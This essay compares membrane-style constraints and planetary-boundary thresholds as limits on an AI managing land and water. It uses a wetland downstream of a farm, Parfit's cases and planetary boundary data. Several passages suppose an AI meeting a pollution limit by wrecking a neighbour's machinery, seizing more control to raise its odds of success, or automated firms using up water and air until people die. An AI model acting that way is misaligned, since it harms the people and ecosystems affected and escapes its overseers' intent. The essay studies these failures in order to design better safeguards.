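# Planetary boundaries or membranes: can limits on the state of the Earth protect ecosystems from AI?

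## What is the difference between a membrane constraint and a threshold constraint?

Membrane constraints and threshold constraints are two kinds of rule that people could place on an artificial intelligence (AI) to keep it from doing serious harm. A membrane constraint forbids any action by the AI that breaks through the layer, such as a person's skin, between a protected living thing and its surroundings. A threshold constraint requires a measured quantity, such as the nitrogen in a river or the area of forest on a continent, to stay on one side of a set value. The membrane idea comes from a small group of AI safety researchers, chiefly Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. Thresholds are much older and are used in many kinds of rules, including speed limits and drinking-water standards. The best-known set for the whole Earth is the planetary boundaries framework, which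 Johan Rockström, Will Steffen and colleagues proposed in 2009.

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a large farm upstream of a wetland. The AI decides how much nitrogen fertiliser to spread, when to spray, and how much river water to pump onto the fields. Rain washes some of the nitrogen into the river, and the river carries it into the wetland, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and rot, the water loses oxygen and the fish suffocate.

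An engineer who enforces a membrane constraint on this AI starts with a list of protected entities: the farmhands, the neighbours, the people in the village downstream, and perhaps some animals. She checks whether each action the AI proposes would breach the membrane of any entity on the list, for example by driving pesticide into a neighbour's lungs or a harvester through his fence. If there would be no breach, the AI may go ahead.

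An engineer who enforces a threshold constraint needs no such list. He puts a gauge where the river enters the wetland and sets one limit for nitrate nitrogen, say 2 milligrams per litre, and another for the water level. He then lets the AI follow only plans under which both readings will very probably stay within their limits all season. He doesn't need to consider whom the nitrogen touched on its way downstream.

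### What counts as a membrane

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, started from a gap he saw in game theory. Bargaining theory predicts the deal two parties will strike partly from what each would get if the talks broke down. That fallback stays fixed only if something protects it during the talks, such as a locked door that keeps an opponent from following someone home. Critch concluded that a theory of how living things deal with one another must include these protective boundaries as well as preferences.

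Critch uses "membrane", or more often "boundary", to mean a physical or cognitive layer that separates a living system from its environment and exists as more than that system's opinion. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. He considered calling the series "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because the word suggests social norms. Chris Lakin, who runs the topic's page on the discussion forum LessWrong as Chipmonk (2023), prefers "membranes" because "boundary" makes readers forget that Critch means more than a norm.

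Membranes are attractive for AI safety because they can be easier to identify than preferences. Anyone with a microscope can tell whether a bacterium's membrane is intact, but nobody knows what the bacterium wants, or whether it wants anything. Lakin makes this argument in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, which presents an intact membrane as the bare minimum of safety, without claiming that it ensures a good life outside it. Critch goes further in a passage that Lakin collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, where he and his co-workers expect the principles for respecting membranes to be simple enough to apply "across species and scales of organization". Davidad is more modest in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, where he agrees that he means humans first, plants and animals "to some degree", and maybe nations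 and institutions.

These researchers borrow the Markov blanket from statistics so that a machine can check their ideas. A Markov blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between an inside and an outside passes. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's mathematics, gives the example of a light that acts on the eyes, which then act on the brain. Anyone who knew the full state of the eyes and the rest of the body's surface would learn nothing more about what the brain does next by looking at the light. Critch splits the blanket into a passive part that the environment mostly controls (perceptions) and an active part that the inside mostly controls (actions).

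No real creature has a perfect blanket, since viruses get in and brain waves leak out. Movement is also a problem, as a grasshopper example in the discussion under the same post shows. When the grasshopper jumps, the parts of the world that shield its insides change location, so anyone who ties the blanket to fixed places must redraw it after every jump. Davidad responds to this kind of problem by defining membranes in a causal model of the world, where the grasshopper is one object with a position, rather than in physical space.

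### Two ways to measure a breach

Critch's measure is infiltration, the information that gets inside without passing through the blanket. Write V for the state of the inside, A for the active part of the blanket, P for the passive part and E for the environment. Infiltration at time t is then the conditional mutual information

I( V(t+1), A(t+1) ; E(t) | V(t), A(t), P(t) ).

This quantity measures how much knowledge of the surroundings would improve a forecast of what the creature will be and do at the next moment, if we already knew everything about the creature and its blanket at this one. If the forecast would not improve at all, the blanket is sealed. The score for a longer period is the average or the maximum over its moments.

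This quantity depends on which histories of the world the modeller counts as likely. In a model where little ever happens, almost any region looks well sealed. The quantity also has no term for who or what caused the leak, so a virus carried in by the wind can produce the same leak as the same virus escaping from a careless laboratory.

Davidad's test does pick out the culprit. He gave it in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, in reply to a reader who had asked what "piercing" a membrane meant. Take a simple model of a person in which all influence from outside arrives by the ordinary routes. Take also the best rival model that uses the same variables and allows influence to cross anywhere. Let m be the amount by which the simple model predicts worse than its rival. The breach that an action causes is

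m (in the world with the action) − m (in the world without it).

An action pierces the membrane when it makes the simple model fail more than it otherwise would have. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce it, because the simple model already includes hearing, but a sound loud enough to damage the body does. Filling the space around someone's house with concrete while they are inside is probably a breach, since any sensible model of people assumes that they can leave the house and walk down the street. But if the person is already a prisoner, adding more concrete doesn't make the model any less accurate, so by this test it isn't a further breach. Withholding a cure from a dying man is "definitely not" a breach, because davidad doesn't count omissions as impacts.

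Advertising was a harder case for davidad. A manipulative advertisement of a familiar kind fits the model of normal human life well enough to pass the test, and he called this a weak point of the concept. One remedy he suggested was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all.

Other readers thought the problem went deeper. One argued that any definition of a membrane will either leave easy ways to destroy a person without touching the membrane or draw it so wide that everyone pierces everyone else's all day, which would make the concept useless. Another correctly objected that the first had offered no proof. Still, Lakin doesn't commit to a single definition in his post, and he claims only that unbroken membranes make up "a good chunk" of safety. The measure also fails to account for consent. Davidad gives the example of a surgeon who cuts into a patient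 to remove a tumour. A guardian AI that followed the measure alone would stop the surgeon. Davidad hopes for "boundary protocols" that would let the patient open the membrane, but he admits that he does not yet see how to fill in their mathematics.

### Why davidad wants such rules

Davidad holds that writing down human values in full is harder than specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and that solving the easier problem would give people more time to solve the harder one. He calls the underlying assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). As he states it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), it is roughly that there is a set of features that humans can understand, each of which gives a finite stretch of the world's future a score of zero or less. Under the hypothesis, humanity very probably survives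 if all the scores are close to zero, and technology within reach can bring them that close.

*Safety First*, a later post on the hypothesis, reproduces the idea as a chain of implications:

all principles that humanity would endorse on full reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

Q is the property that the AI must preserve. It covers far less than the whole of human ethics, so people might be able to write it down, but rather more than bare survival. Davidad was optimistic that such a Q exists largely because of work by Critch and by Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the mathematics of agents. If Q is mostly a matter of keeping membranes intact, the AI needs little ethics and no aesthetics. It would stop murders and pandemics but would not cure cancer, because cancer happens inside the membrane.

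The best illustration of the hypothesis is a good threshold constraint and does not involve membranes. A person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The example comes from Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan, *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, and *Safety First* repeats it.

Davidad argues from history that laws draw bright lines around things that count as definitely bad, and he thinks that drawing these lines ever more formally has done a great deal to reduce bad things overall. A commenter on Lakin's compilation offered a counterexample in which an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run any of it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone starves, though nobody's membrane has been touched. Someone replied that an AI that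 had promised to support people would be stealing from them if it stopped, but this helps only where there was a promise. The counterexample seems right, and davidad's plan partly addresses it by adding a handful of positive tasks, such as supplying clean water, to the prohibitions. Kolly and Segerie caution that davidad was confident only of a few weeks of safety while someone finds a better solution, and that relying on a partial list for decades could be risky.

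Davidad has since marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, the research programme he designed for ARIA, a British government funding agency.

### Limits on the state of the Earth

The planetary boundaries framework defines safety without reference to individuals. Rockström and 27 other scientists identified nine processes that regulate the Earth's stability, including climate change, biodiversity loss, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, and ocean acidification. The framework tracks each process with one or more measurable quantities, called control variables. For each control variable it sets a planetary boundary, the value that scientists judge to be the safe limit. The Earth is within its "safe operating space" when every control variable is within its limit. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*, the 2025 assessment found seven of the nine processes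 beyond their safe limits. Crossing a boundary need not have immediate or drastic effects, but it raises the risk of abrupt or irreversible change. Nobody designed these limits for an AI, but an engineer can give an AI a limit on a measurable quantity.

### The two rules in symbols

Let i range over the protected entities, let B_i(a) be the breach that action a causes to entity i, and let ε be a small tolerance. The membrane constraint is:

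permit a only if B_i(a) ≤ ε for every i.

For the threshold constraint, let π be a policy, meaning a complete plan for what the AI does in each circumstance it might meet. Let x_k(t) be the value of variable k at time t, L_k its limit, T the end of the period and δ the risk that people will accept:

choose a π for which Pr( x_k(t) ≤ L_k for every k and every t up to T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Where the limit is a floor, as with forest cover, the sign is reversed. The probability is that of meeting all the limits at once. An AI that kept each of nine independent variables within its limit with 98 per cent probability would keep all nine within their limits with a probability of only about 83 per cent.

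As the subscripts show, the membrane constraint applies to each individual separately, so a gain to one cannot make up for a breach to another. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes Davidad's earlier proposal for a "night watchman" AI that follows the same principle. He scored it by the worst-off citizen, counting both how far others violate that citizen's membrane and how far the citizen falls short of a baseline of natural resources. A threshold constraint on an aggregate state, such as global forest cover, applies to a total, so there is no worst-off citizen to score it by.

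The two constraints are also measured differently. Measuring B_i(a) requires finding the blankets and then comparing the world with one in which the AI did something else, which no instrument can observe. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* reports that a causal discovery researcher, asked whether existing methods could find agents in the real world, answered "yeah possibly". For the threshold constraint, the wetland gauge exists, and an outsider who distrusts the AI can read it. The difficulty is forecasting, because the AI must choose its plan in March, months before the algae bloom in August.

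An AI can also breach a threshold constraint because of what others do. Suppose the river reaches the farms with 0.5 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per litre already in it, the AI's farm adds 0.8 and a second farm adds 0.5. The gauge reads 1.8, within the limit of 2. Next year the second farm expands and adds 0.9, so the gauge reads 2.2. The AI is now in breach, though it has done the same as before. This cannot happen under a membrane constraint with davidad's measure, which counts only the difference that the AI's own action makes. For the same reason, a membrane constraint always permits the AI to do nothing, whereas a threshold constraint may rule out every available plan, including doing nothing, if they all end above the limit.

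The membrane constraint applies to each action separately, so an AI could take a thousand actions that each breach a membrane by half of ε and satisfy the constraint every time. The threshold constraint applies to the resulting state, so it limits the accumulated effect of those actions. It also lets the AI spread more fertiliser in spring if it spreads less in summer. But it doesn't restrict how the AI stays within the threshold, so an AI could keep the gauge under 2 by wrecking its neighbour's machinery.

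Davidad saw this danger in outcome rules generally. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), he proposed scoring whole trajectories, including actions as well as states, because otherwise "the ends may always justify the means". He also wanted to cap the score at a reasonable probability, for example 98 per cent, so that an AI could stop once it got there. Without the cap, it would have to make success as likely as possible, and it could always improve its odds a little by taking more control. The 1 − δ in the threshold constraint serves the same purpose.

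One system can include both kinds of constraint. A threshold on variable k can be written as a feature f_k, the smaller of zero and L_k − max x_k(t), where L_k is the limit and the maximum is taken over the period. f_k is zero if the variable never exceeds its limit, and otherwise falls below zero by the size of the largest excess, so it has the form that the deontic sufficiency hypothesis requires of a feature. The same list of features could therefore include the limit on the wetland's nitrate and the constraint protecting the neighbour's lungs. Davidad already needs entries like the nitrate limit, since he concedes that his membranes do not cover a person's food, water or air.

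## Why do membranes leave ecosystems unprotected?

Under Lakin's post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a reader asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would pierce their membrane. "Almost surely not," davidad answered. He added that an AI safety agenda built on membranes would therefore also need a handful of constructive goals, naming clean water, sustenance and "hospitable atmospheric conditions". In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (February 2024), he also agreed with Lakin that "clean water" and "clean air" would probably need their own specifications.

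His answer follows from how he measures a breach. A person with nothing to eat looks for food, grows weak and dies, as any reasonable model of people would predict. A model in which influence reaches her only by the ordinary routes predicts this as well as the rival model does, so the measured breach is zero.

Davidad was thinking mainly of people, who at least have skins. A wetland doesn't have even that.

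### No agreed edge

The edge of the wetland downstream of the AI's farm could be drawn in several places. One surveyor might put it at the August waterline and another at the line the spring floods reach. A third might draw it around the whole valley that drains into the wetland, which would put the farm inside. The wetland's ducks also spend half the year somewhere else. Each line suits some purpose, but no physical feature of the wetland makes one of them the right one. Critch wanted a membrane to be a real layer that exists regardless of what anyone thinks, and the wetland has no such layer.

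A Markov blanket doesn't help much. Rain falls on every square metre of the wetland, groundwater seeps up through the bed, and birds and seeds land anywhere. Any set of variables that shielded the inside from all this would have to include most of the wetland, leaving hardly any inside to protect.

Davidad mentions another use for boundaries in his dialogue with Lakin. A modeller can divide a moving fluid into cells and track the net flow across the sides of each one. An engineer could divide the wetland this way to follow nitrogen through it. But she would choose the cells for convenience, and water would constantly cross their sides without harming anything.

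The wetland would die if nothing crossed its edge. Another of Lakin's readers raised a similar problem about single cells. Cells often let viruses in, as they do nutrients, and the reader couldn't see why the virus's entry is a violation and the nutrient's isn't, unless we consider what the cell would prefer. Nitrate is a harder case because small amounts feed the reeds and large amounts kill the fish. An engineer who wants to allow the small amounts and prevent the large ones needs a figure for how much is too much, and she won't find it by looking at the wetland's edge.

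### Harm through shared water

Suppose she gives up on protecting the wetland as a whole and lists its fish as protected entities instead. Davidad's measure then handles some kinds of pollution well. If the AI spills pesticide into the river and it damages the fish from within, that is a breach however far the pesticide has travelled, because the measure compares the world with the spill to the world without it.

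Fertiliser kills the fish differently, because the rotting algae leave the water short of oxygen. Less oxygen enters each fish through its gills, which is the usual route, so nothing has forced its way in. Any decent model of a fish also predicts that it will die without oxygen. The AI changed the water, which isn't inside any creature's membrane.

Davidad could reply that water so low in oxygen falls outside the "operating conditions" of a fish's membrane, just as a deafening noise falls outside those of a person's. That might work, but he would have to explain why a fish without oxygen is different from a person without food. He would also have to set a minimum oxygen level, which would be a limit on the state of the lake.

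### A thousand small additions

Suppose a lake can tolerate 100 units of a pollutant a year, and 1,000 farms, each run by its own AI, add 0.2 units apiece. An engineer who inspects any one farm will find no fish that it has harmed, but together the farms add 200 units, double the limit. If one farm stops, the lake still receives 199.8 units. Five hundred farms would have to stop to bring the total down to 100.

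One of Lakin's commenters had the same worry about a billion AIs that each release a little toxic gas and together make the planet uninhabitable. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of society-wide risks from AI, give a real example. The lead in a single meal may be too little to notice, but it builds up over time and damages mental health. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration's testing rules exist to prevent such harms.

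In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that people reason badly about such cases because they ignore effects that nobody can perceive. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Every day each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. Then the torturers change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers just as much, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, none of these torturers would be doing wrong. Parfit found that absurd and concluded that each acts just as wrongly as before.

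An engineer who gives a membrane constraint a tolerance ε makes the same mistake, because each torturer's effect on each victim is smaller than ε.

How she should mend the rule depends on why the torturers are acting wrongly, and Parfit changed his mind about that. In 1984 he offered two explanations: either each torturer causes a great deal of suffering, spread thinly over a thousand people, or each is wrong to join a group that together causes the suffering. He thought it safer to rely on the group, since many people doubt that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepted his conclusion about imperceptible effects but called his three main arguments for it "highly questionable". In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups and relied on the effects of single acts. To leave out the special wickedness of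 torturers, he switched his example to drivers in a city like Los Angeles who don't repair the devices that clean their exhaust.

If single acts are what matter, the engineer could add up the breach that an action causes to all the protected entities and forbid the action when the sum is too large:

permit a only if Σ_i B_i(a) ≤ ε.

This sum counts each torturer as doing harm. It would count each farm too if every extra unit of pollution did the same extra harm. But suppose 150 units are enough to kill all the fish. If any one farm stopped polluting and the others continued, the lake would still receive 199.8 units and the fish would still die, so the sum for each farm is zero.

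Parfit calls such an outcome overdetermined. He thought that a polluter could still be acting wrongly if there was some chance that enough others would hold back, because holding back might do some good and couldn't do any harm. This argument doesn't hold if the polluter would lose something by holding back, as a farm that needs to grow a crop would. It also gives an AI no reason to stop if the AI is certain that the other 999 farms will carry on.

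The group explanation does better with the dead fish, because it depends on whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. But it is hard to say which farms are in the set. In his book, Parfit had defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Any 500 of the 1,000 farms could have kept the lake within its limit, so there are an enormous number of smallest groups, and each farm belongs to some of them and not to others. Parfit had already met this problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners when four would have been enough. It was one of his reasons for going back to single acts.

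A gauge in the lake reads 200 whichever explanation is right. It shows that there is something to cut, but not how much each farm should cut, which is a separate problem.

Parfit also gave a historical explanation for why people ignore small effects. In a small community, a person can do great harm only by seriously harming a few neighbours, who will have good reason to complain. Membranes suit such communities because every breach has an identifiable victim, but they are much less suited to an AI that manages the drainage of half a continent, where great harm can consist of many small effects.

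### The production web

Critch had described a failure of this kind on a global scale a year before he began his series on membranes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* he imagines that companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and that those that automate fastest outcompete the rest. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and real estate trade more and more with one another, until they can build and run everything they need without people. Critch calls these firms a "production web". Regulators can't follow what they are doing, and because goods are so cheap, hardly anyone can make a legal case that the firms cause harm. The firms gradually use up the arable land, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

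No firm in the story is primarily responsible. Critch says the same events can also be described as the result of competitive pressure to produce, in which case it hardly matters which firm takes which step. Critch and Russell retell the story and compare its economy to an algal bloom, which takes in sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes gives off toxins that harm fish and swimmers.

The story could end the same way even if every firm in it obeyed a membrane constraint. A firm can pump an aquifer dry from its own land without entering anyone's body or home.

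This story is fiction, and it rests on an assumption about the firms' goals. In Critch's version, the software has picked up its goals from business practice, and nobody can read what they are. Software that faithfully served a firm's shareholders would not use up the water they drink, so it might well change the ending for people. It would do less for ecosystems, because shareholders who protect their own drinking water may not care about a marsh they have never seen.

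### Loss of habitat

The same thing that happens to people at the end of that story happens to other animals whenever someone drains a marsh. Davidad's measure would probably stop an AI from concreting people into their house. But suppose the AI fills a pond with concrete in autumn, after the frogs that breed there have left to spend the winter in nearby woods. It doesn't trap or touch any frogs. When they return in spring, they find no pond and produce no young. Each frog may live out its natural life with its membrane intact, but within some years the valley has no frogs.

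The AI hasn't harmed the next generation by davidad's measure either, since frogs that never hatch have no membranes. This seems to be the most serious of the four gaps. A better model of the fish or a smaller ε could close some of the others, but even perfect measurement of what happens to existing frogs wouldn't show that no more will hatch.

### Wider membranes

When the reader asked about food, Lakin replied that it depends on how far out we can find the membranes, and that they might extend to property rights. The reader partly agreed, but pointed out that his food sources belonged to a farmer, not to him. Lakin's suggestion would protect the farmer, but it would help the people who eat the food only as long as the farmer chose to grow it. A wetland would be less protected, because its owner may drain it, and an AI with enough money can become its owner. Property rights also wouldn't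 protect the ducks or the air above the water, because nobody owns them.

Another commenter suggested that part of a person's membrane might extend over the things they care about or that affect their survival. That would cover the river, but it would put the same river inside the membrane of everyone who depends on it. If two villages each have the river's whole flow inside their membrane, either village breaches the other's membrane whenever it draws water.

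This supports the critic among Lakin's readers who warned that people would constantly pierce a wide membrane. He gave the example of a membrane as large as the US state a person lives in. Ordinary life could continue there only if we assume that everybody has consented to it, and then the membrane "isn't doing any work". He is clearly right about cases where two parties need the same river.

A small tolerance would let the villagers drink, but the safe amount shrinks as the number of farms grows. The largest safe tolerance per farm is 0.1 units for 1,000 farms on the lake, 0.01 for 10,000, and 0.0001 for a million. To set it, the engineer has to know how many other farms there are and how much the lake can take, and she can't learn either from a membrane. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* had a similar difficulty with human bodies. He asked how much of a toxin he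 could give someone before it became a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in his breath or a little alcohol was acceptable. He could not think of one rule that would answer all such questions.

The same commenter had a more practical idea. Where several boundaries are possible, people can settle on one through law and custom, as they already do for property and towns. Developers could then build AI systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects. A parliament can draw a nature reserve around the wetland, and an AI can easily check whether its diggers are about to cross the line, so frogs inside the reserve would keep their pond. But the line doesn't stop nitrate from a farm ten kilometres upstream, or pumps that empty the river before it reaches the reserve. To prevent that damage, parliament has to set a maximum for the nitrate entering the reserve and a minimum for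 the water. These limits are threshold constraints, and the boundary only determines where to measure them.

One of Lakin's readers thought that groups such as friendships, families and cities have membranes of their own, each as strong as the members' efforts to preserve it. It is hard to find a comparable effort in an ecosystem such as a marsh, where beavers mend their dams but herons eat the frogs. A marsh may be more like the fully remote company that another reader brought up, where the only coherent membranes seem to be the bodies of the staff. The first reader wanted to count every possible membrane and give each a weight, with most of the weight going to individual humans, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight a marsh gets.

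The remaining option is to protect every organism individually. The rule would bind only the AI, so herons could still eat frogs. But the AI could not plough a field, because it would cut through worms. Nor could it trap the rats that eat seabirds' eggs on an island, even to save the birds. In an example from Parfit, many fishermen share a large lake, and each catches as much as he can. Each takes only a trivial amount from any one of the others, but after a few seasons they can't feed their children. A rule that protected each fish would ban fishing altogether, while a rule that left fish out would let a fisherman catch the last one. A sensible rule would allow some fishing, depending on how many fish are left in the lake. Even a complete list of organisms would also have left out the frogs that never hatched.

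Davidad's remedy, the short list of constructive goals, is more promising than any of these. Clean water and a hospitable atmosphere are conditions of the shared world, which is roughly where the missing protection belongs. But he chose his examples with people in mind. An AI could pipe in clean water from a treatment plant, grow food in greenhouses and keep the air breathable while the wetland rotted. To protect the wetland, the list would also need entries for its water level, the oxygen in its water and perhaps the number of frogs. Lakin hoped that the list would stay "tractably small", but neither he nor davidad proposed a way to choose the quantities or set their values.

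## How are planetary boundaries set, and where do they stand now?

The planetary boundaries framework has a method for choosing quantities and setting their values. Scientists have revised the results several times since 2009, and some of the numbers have changed a lot. An engineer who wanted to use one in a threshold constraint would need to know which edition it came from and how strong the evidence for it was.

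### The procedure

To set a boundary, scientists first choose a process that regulates the whole Earth and that people can disturb. Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025) look for processes that keep conditions on Earth steady, help it recover from shocks and support life. Their report, *Planetary Health Check 2025*, is the second in a yearly series from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The framework has had nine processes from the start, though a few of their names have changed.

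Scientists next choose a control variable. It has to track the process, and they have to be able to measure it both now and in the distant past so that they can compare the values. A variable that meets one of these requirements may not meet the other. For ocean acidification, the framework uses the saturation state of aragonite, a mineral from which corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells. Findlay and Feely (2026), in *Revisiting the ocean acidification planetary boundary*, think acidity itself would be a better choice. More kinds of sea life respond to it, and boron isotopes preserve a record of past acidity. There is no widely accepted method for reading aragonite saturation directly from the geological record.

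A control variable can also measure something too far removed from the damage. The control variable for nitrogen is the amount that people deliberately take from the air for agriculture each year. Suppose one farm spreads 100 kilograms of nitrogen on a field and its crops take up 90, while its neighbour spreads 80 and its crops take up 50. The first farm loses 10 kilograms to the river and the second loses 30, yet the first ranks worse on the control variable because it spreads more. Sakschewski and colleagues propose using the surplus that crops don't take up instead, which would rank the second farm as worse.

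The third step is to choose a reference state. The framework uses the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age. Agriculture, cities and writing arose in this period, and it is the only state of the Earth that scientists know can support societies like today's. Sakschewski and colleagues think it could last another 50,000 years if people don't set off too many irreversible changes.

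The scientists then estimate the range of values over which the risk of leaving that state rises, since the evidence rarely points to a single value. They draw on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, computer models, evidence of past climates, and what experts know about feedbacks and tipping points. They see little danger at one end of the range and think serious damage is likely at the other, which PIK calls the high-risk line.

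Finally, they place the planetary boundary at the cautious end. If the range for variable k runs from a_k to b_k, the limit is:

L_k = a_k where higher values are worse, as with carbon dioxide;

L_k = b_k where lower values are worse, as with forest cover.

Deciding how much caution is enough requires a value judgement as well as a scientific one. The procedure for setting a boundary does not require a tipping point anywhere in the range.

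### Carbon dioxide worked through

For climate, Rockström and colleagues used the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million (ppm), as the main control variable. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have measured it since the late 1950s, and air bubbles trapped in polar ice provide a record of earlier concentrations. For most of the Holocene it stayed between roughly 260 and 280 ppm.

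*A safe operating space for humanity* (2009) based the range mostly on the history of the Earth's ice. The Earth was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100, so Rockström and colleagues put the danger to the polar ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm and took the lower figure as the limit.

They had two supporting reasons. Some parts of the Earth, such as Arctic summer sea ice, were already changing quickly in 2009, when the carbon dioxide concentration was 387 ppm. They also suspected that ordinary climate models underestimated long-term warming. Most models gave about 3 °C of eventual warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but left out slow feedbacks, such as the shrinking of ice sheets that reflect sunlight. With those included, the estimate was about 6 °C.

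A rough formula shows how much this matters. If S is the warming from one doubling and C is the concentration, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide is about

S × log₂(C / 280).

At 350 ppm this gives 1.0 °C of warming if S is 3 and 1.9 °C if S is 6. At 450 ppm it gives 2.1 °C or 4.1 °C. A limit of 350 ppm therefore keeps the eventual warming below 2 °C whether or not the pessimists about feedbacks are right, while a limit of 450 ppm allows more than 2 °C in either case.

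Six years later, in *Planetary Boundaries* (2015), Will Steffen and colleagues lowered the top of the range from 550 to 450 ppm, after more evidence about heatwaves, heavy rain and the loss of polar ice. They left the limit at 350 ppm. Carbon dioxide had passed that level around 1988, two decades before Rockström and colleagues proposed it as the limit.

Climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which measures how much human activity has changed the balance between energy reaching the Earth and energy leaving it. It counts the warming from carbon dioxide, methane and other gases, minus the cooling from some kinds of air pollution. The limit is 1 watt per square metre, and the high-risk line is 1.5.

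The two limits on climate are not equally strict. A standard approximation, which Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published in 1998, gives the forcing from carbon dioxide alone as

5.35 × ln(C / 280) watts per square metre.

By this formula, 350 ppm of carbon dioxide produces about 1.2 watts of forcing, which is already over the forcing limit. The high-risk line of 1.5 watts corresponds to about 371 ppm, far below the high-risk line of 450 ppm for carbon dioxide. Scientists can therefore put climate change in the high-risk zone even though carbon dioxide has not reached 450 ppm.

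### What changed between 2009 and 2023

Rockström and colleagues set limits for seven of the nine processes and found that people had exceeded three of them, the limits for climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. In 2015, Steffen and colleagues found that four limits had been exceeded. Katherine Richardson and colleagues, in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023), set limits for all nine processes for the first time and found that six had been exceeded. Most of the control variables changed between the first assessment and the third.

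In 2009 the limit for land use was set at 15 per cent of the world's ice-free land turned into cropland, and people had turned about 12 per cent. Steffen and colleagues switched to the share of original forest still standing, because forests have a stronger influence on climate through the carbon they store, the water they release and the sunlight they absorb. They set the minimum at 75 per cent, and about 62 per cent was left, so people had crossed the new limit.

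The original freshwater limit allowed people to consume 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, and they were consuming about 2,600. But a dam can disrupt a river's natural flow without consuming much water, and the limit didn't cover soil moisture, on which most plants depend. Richardson and colleagues therefore measured the share of the world's land where rivers or soils had become unusually wet or dry. Some land is always in that condition, so they set the limit at the upper end of the pre-industrial range, and found that the share had exceeded it.

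Rockström and colleagues measured the state of living nature only by the extinction rate. They set the boundary at 10 extinctions a year for every million species, and the actual rate was probably over 100. Steffen and colleagues renamed this boundary biosphere integrity and kept the extinction rate as a measure of genetic diversity. They also added a stopgap measure of ecosystem function, an index of how intact each ecosystem's populations were. Richardson and colleagues replaced that index with the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent, because this share is more clearly linked to how the Earth system works and all other life on land depends on the energy from plant growth.

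The 2009 nitrogen limit was 35 million tonnes a year, which Rockström and colleagues called a first guess. In 2015, Steffen and colleagues raised it to 62 million, based on a later study of the damage nitrogen does to lakes and rivers. The first phosphorus limit was meant to stop large parts of the ocean from losing their oxygen. Phosphorus harms lakes and rivers at much lower levels, so Steffen and colleagues added a stricter limit of 6.2 million tonnes a year on phosphorus in fertiliser.

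Aerosols, the fine particles in haze and smoke, had no limit in 2009 and only a regional one, for South Asia, in 2015. Richardson and colleagues used the difference in aerosol levels between the two hemispheres as a global measure, because a much hazier north can shift the tropical rains. They also set a numerical limit of zero on the release of synthetic chemicals and other "novel entities" without adequate safety testing. Steffen and colleagues had introduced that term to cover such things as plastics and modified organisms. Unlike the other control variables, this one measures how well regulators do their job rather than the state of the Earth.

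The count of exceeded limits has since risen to seven. The sequence of three, four, six and seven is a poor record of decline, because each addition came with a change in how the limit was defined or measured. Land and fresh water joined the list when their control variables changed, and novel entities joined when they first got one. Ocean acidification, the seventh, joined in 2025 along with a new baseline.

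That doesn't show that the scientists were trying to find more boundaries crossed. The new nitrogen limit was far more lenient than the old one, and people still exceeded it. In 2025 Sakschewski and colleagues also relaxed both freshwater limits, from 10.2 to 12.9 per cent of land for rivers and from 11.1 to 12.4 per cent for soil. The reasons for the new control variables are also mostly good. But a single control variable, followed over time, is a better guide to whether the state of the Earth is getting worse than the number of boundaries crossed.

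### The latest values

The newest edition is *Planetary Health Check 2026* by Caesar, Rockström and many co-authors, which PIK published on 21 September 2026. PIK's public summary, *Planetary Health Check* (2026), again reports that seven of the nine boundaries have been crossed.

The limits and high-risk lines in the table come from the 2025 edition. The 2026 values come from Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive page by the studio that draws the series' figures. The page was online by July, two months before the report, so some of its values may be preliminary.

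| Process | Control variable | Limit | High-risk line | 2025 value | 2026 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 423 | 426 |
| Climate change | Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.97 | 3.1 |
| Biosphere integrity: genetic diversity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 | 100 |
| Biosphere integrity: ecosystem function | Human take of plant growth, as a share of pre-industrial growth | 10% | 20% | 30% | 21% |
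| Land-system change | Forest left, as a share of original forest | at least 75% | 54% | 59% | 64% |
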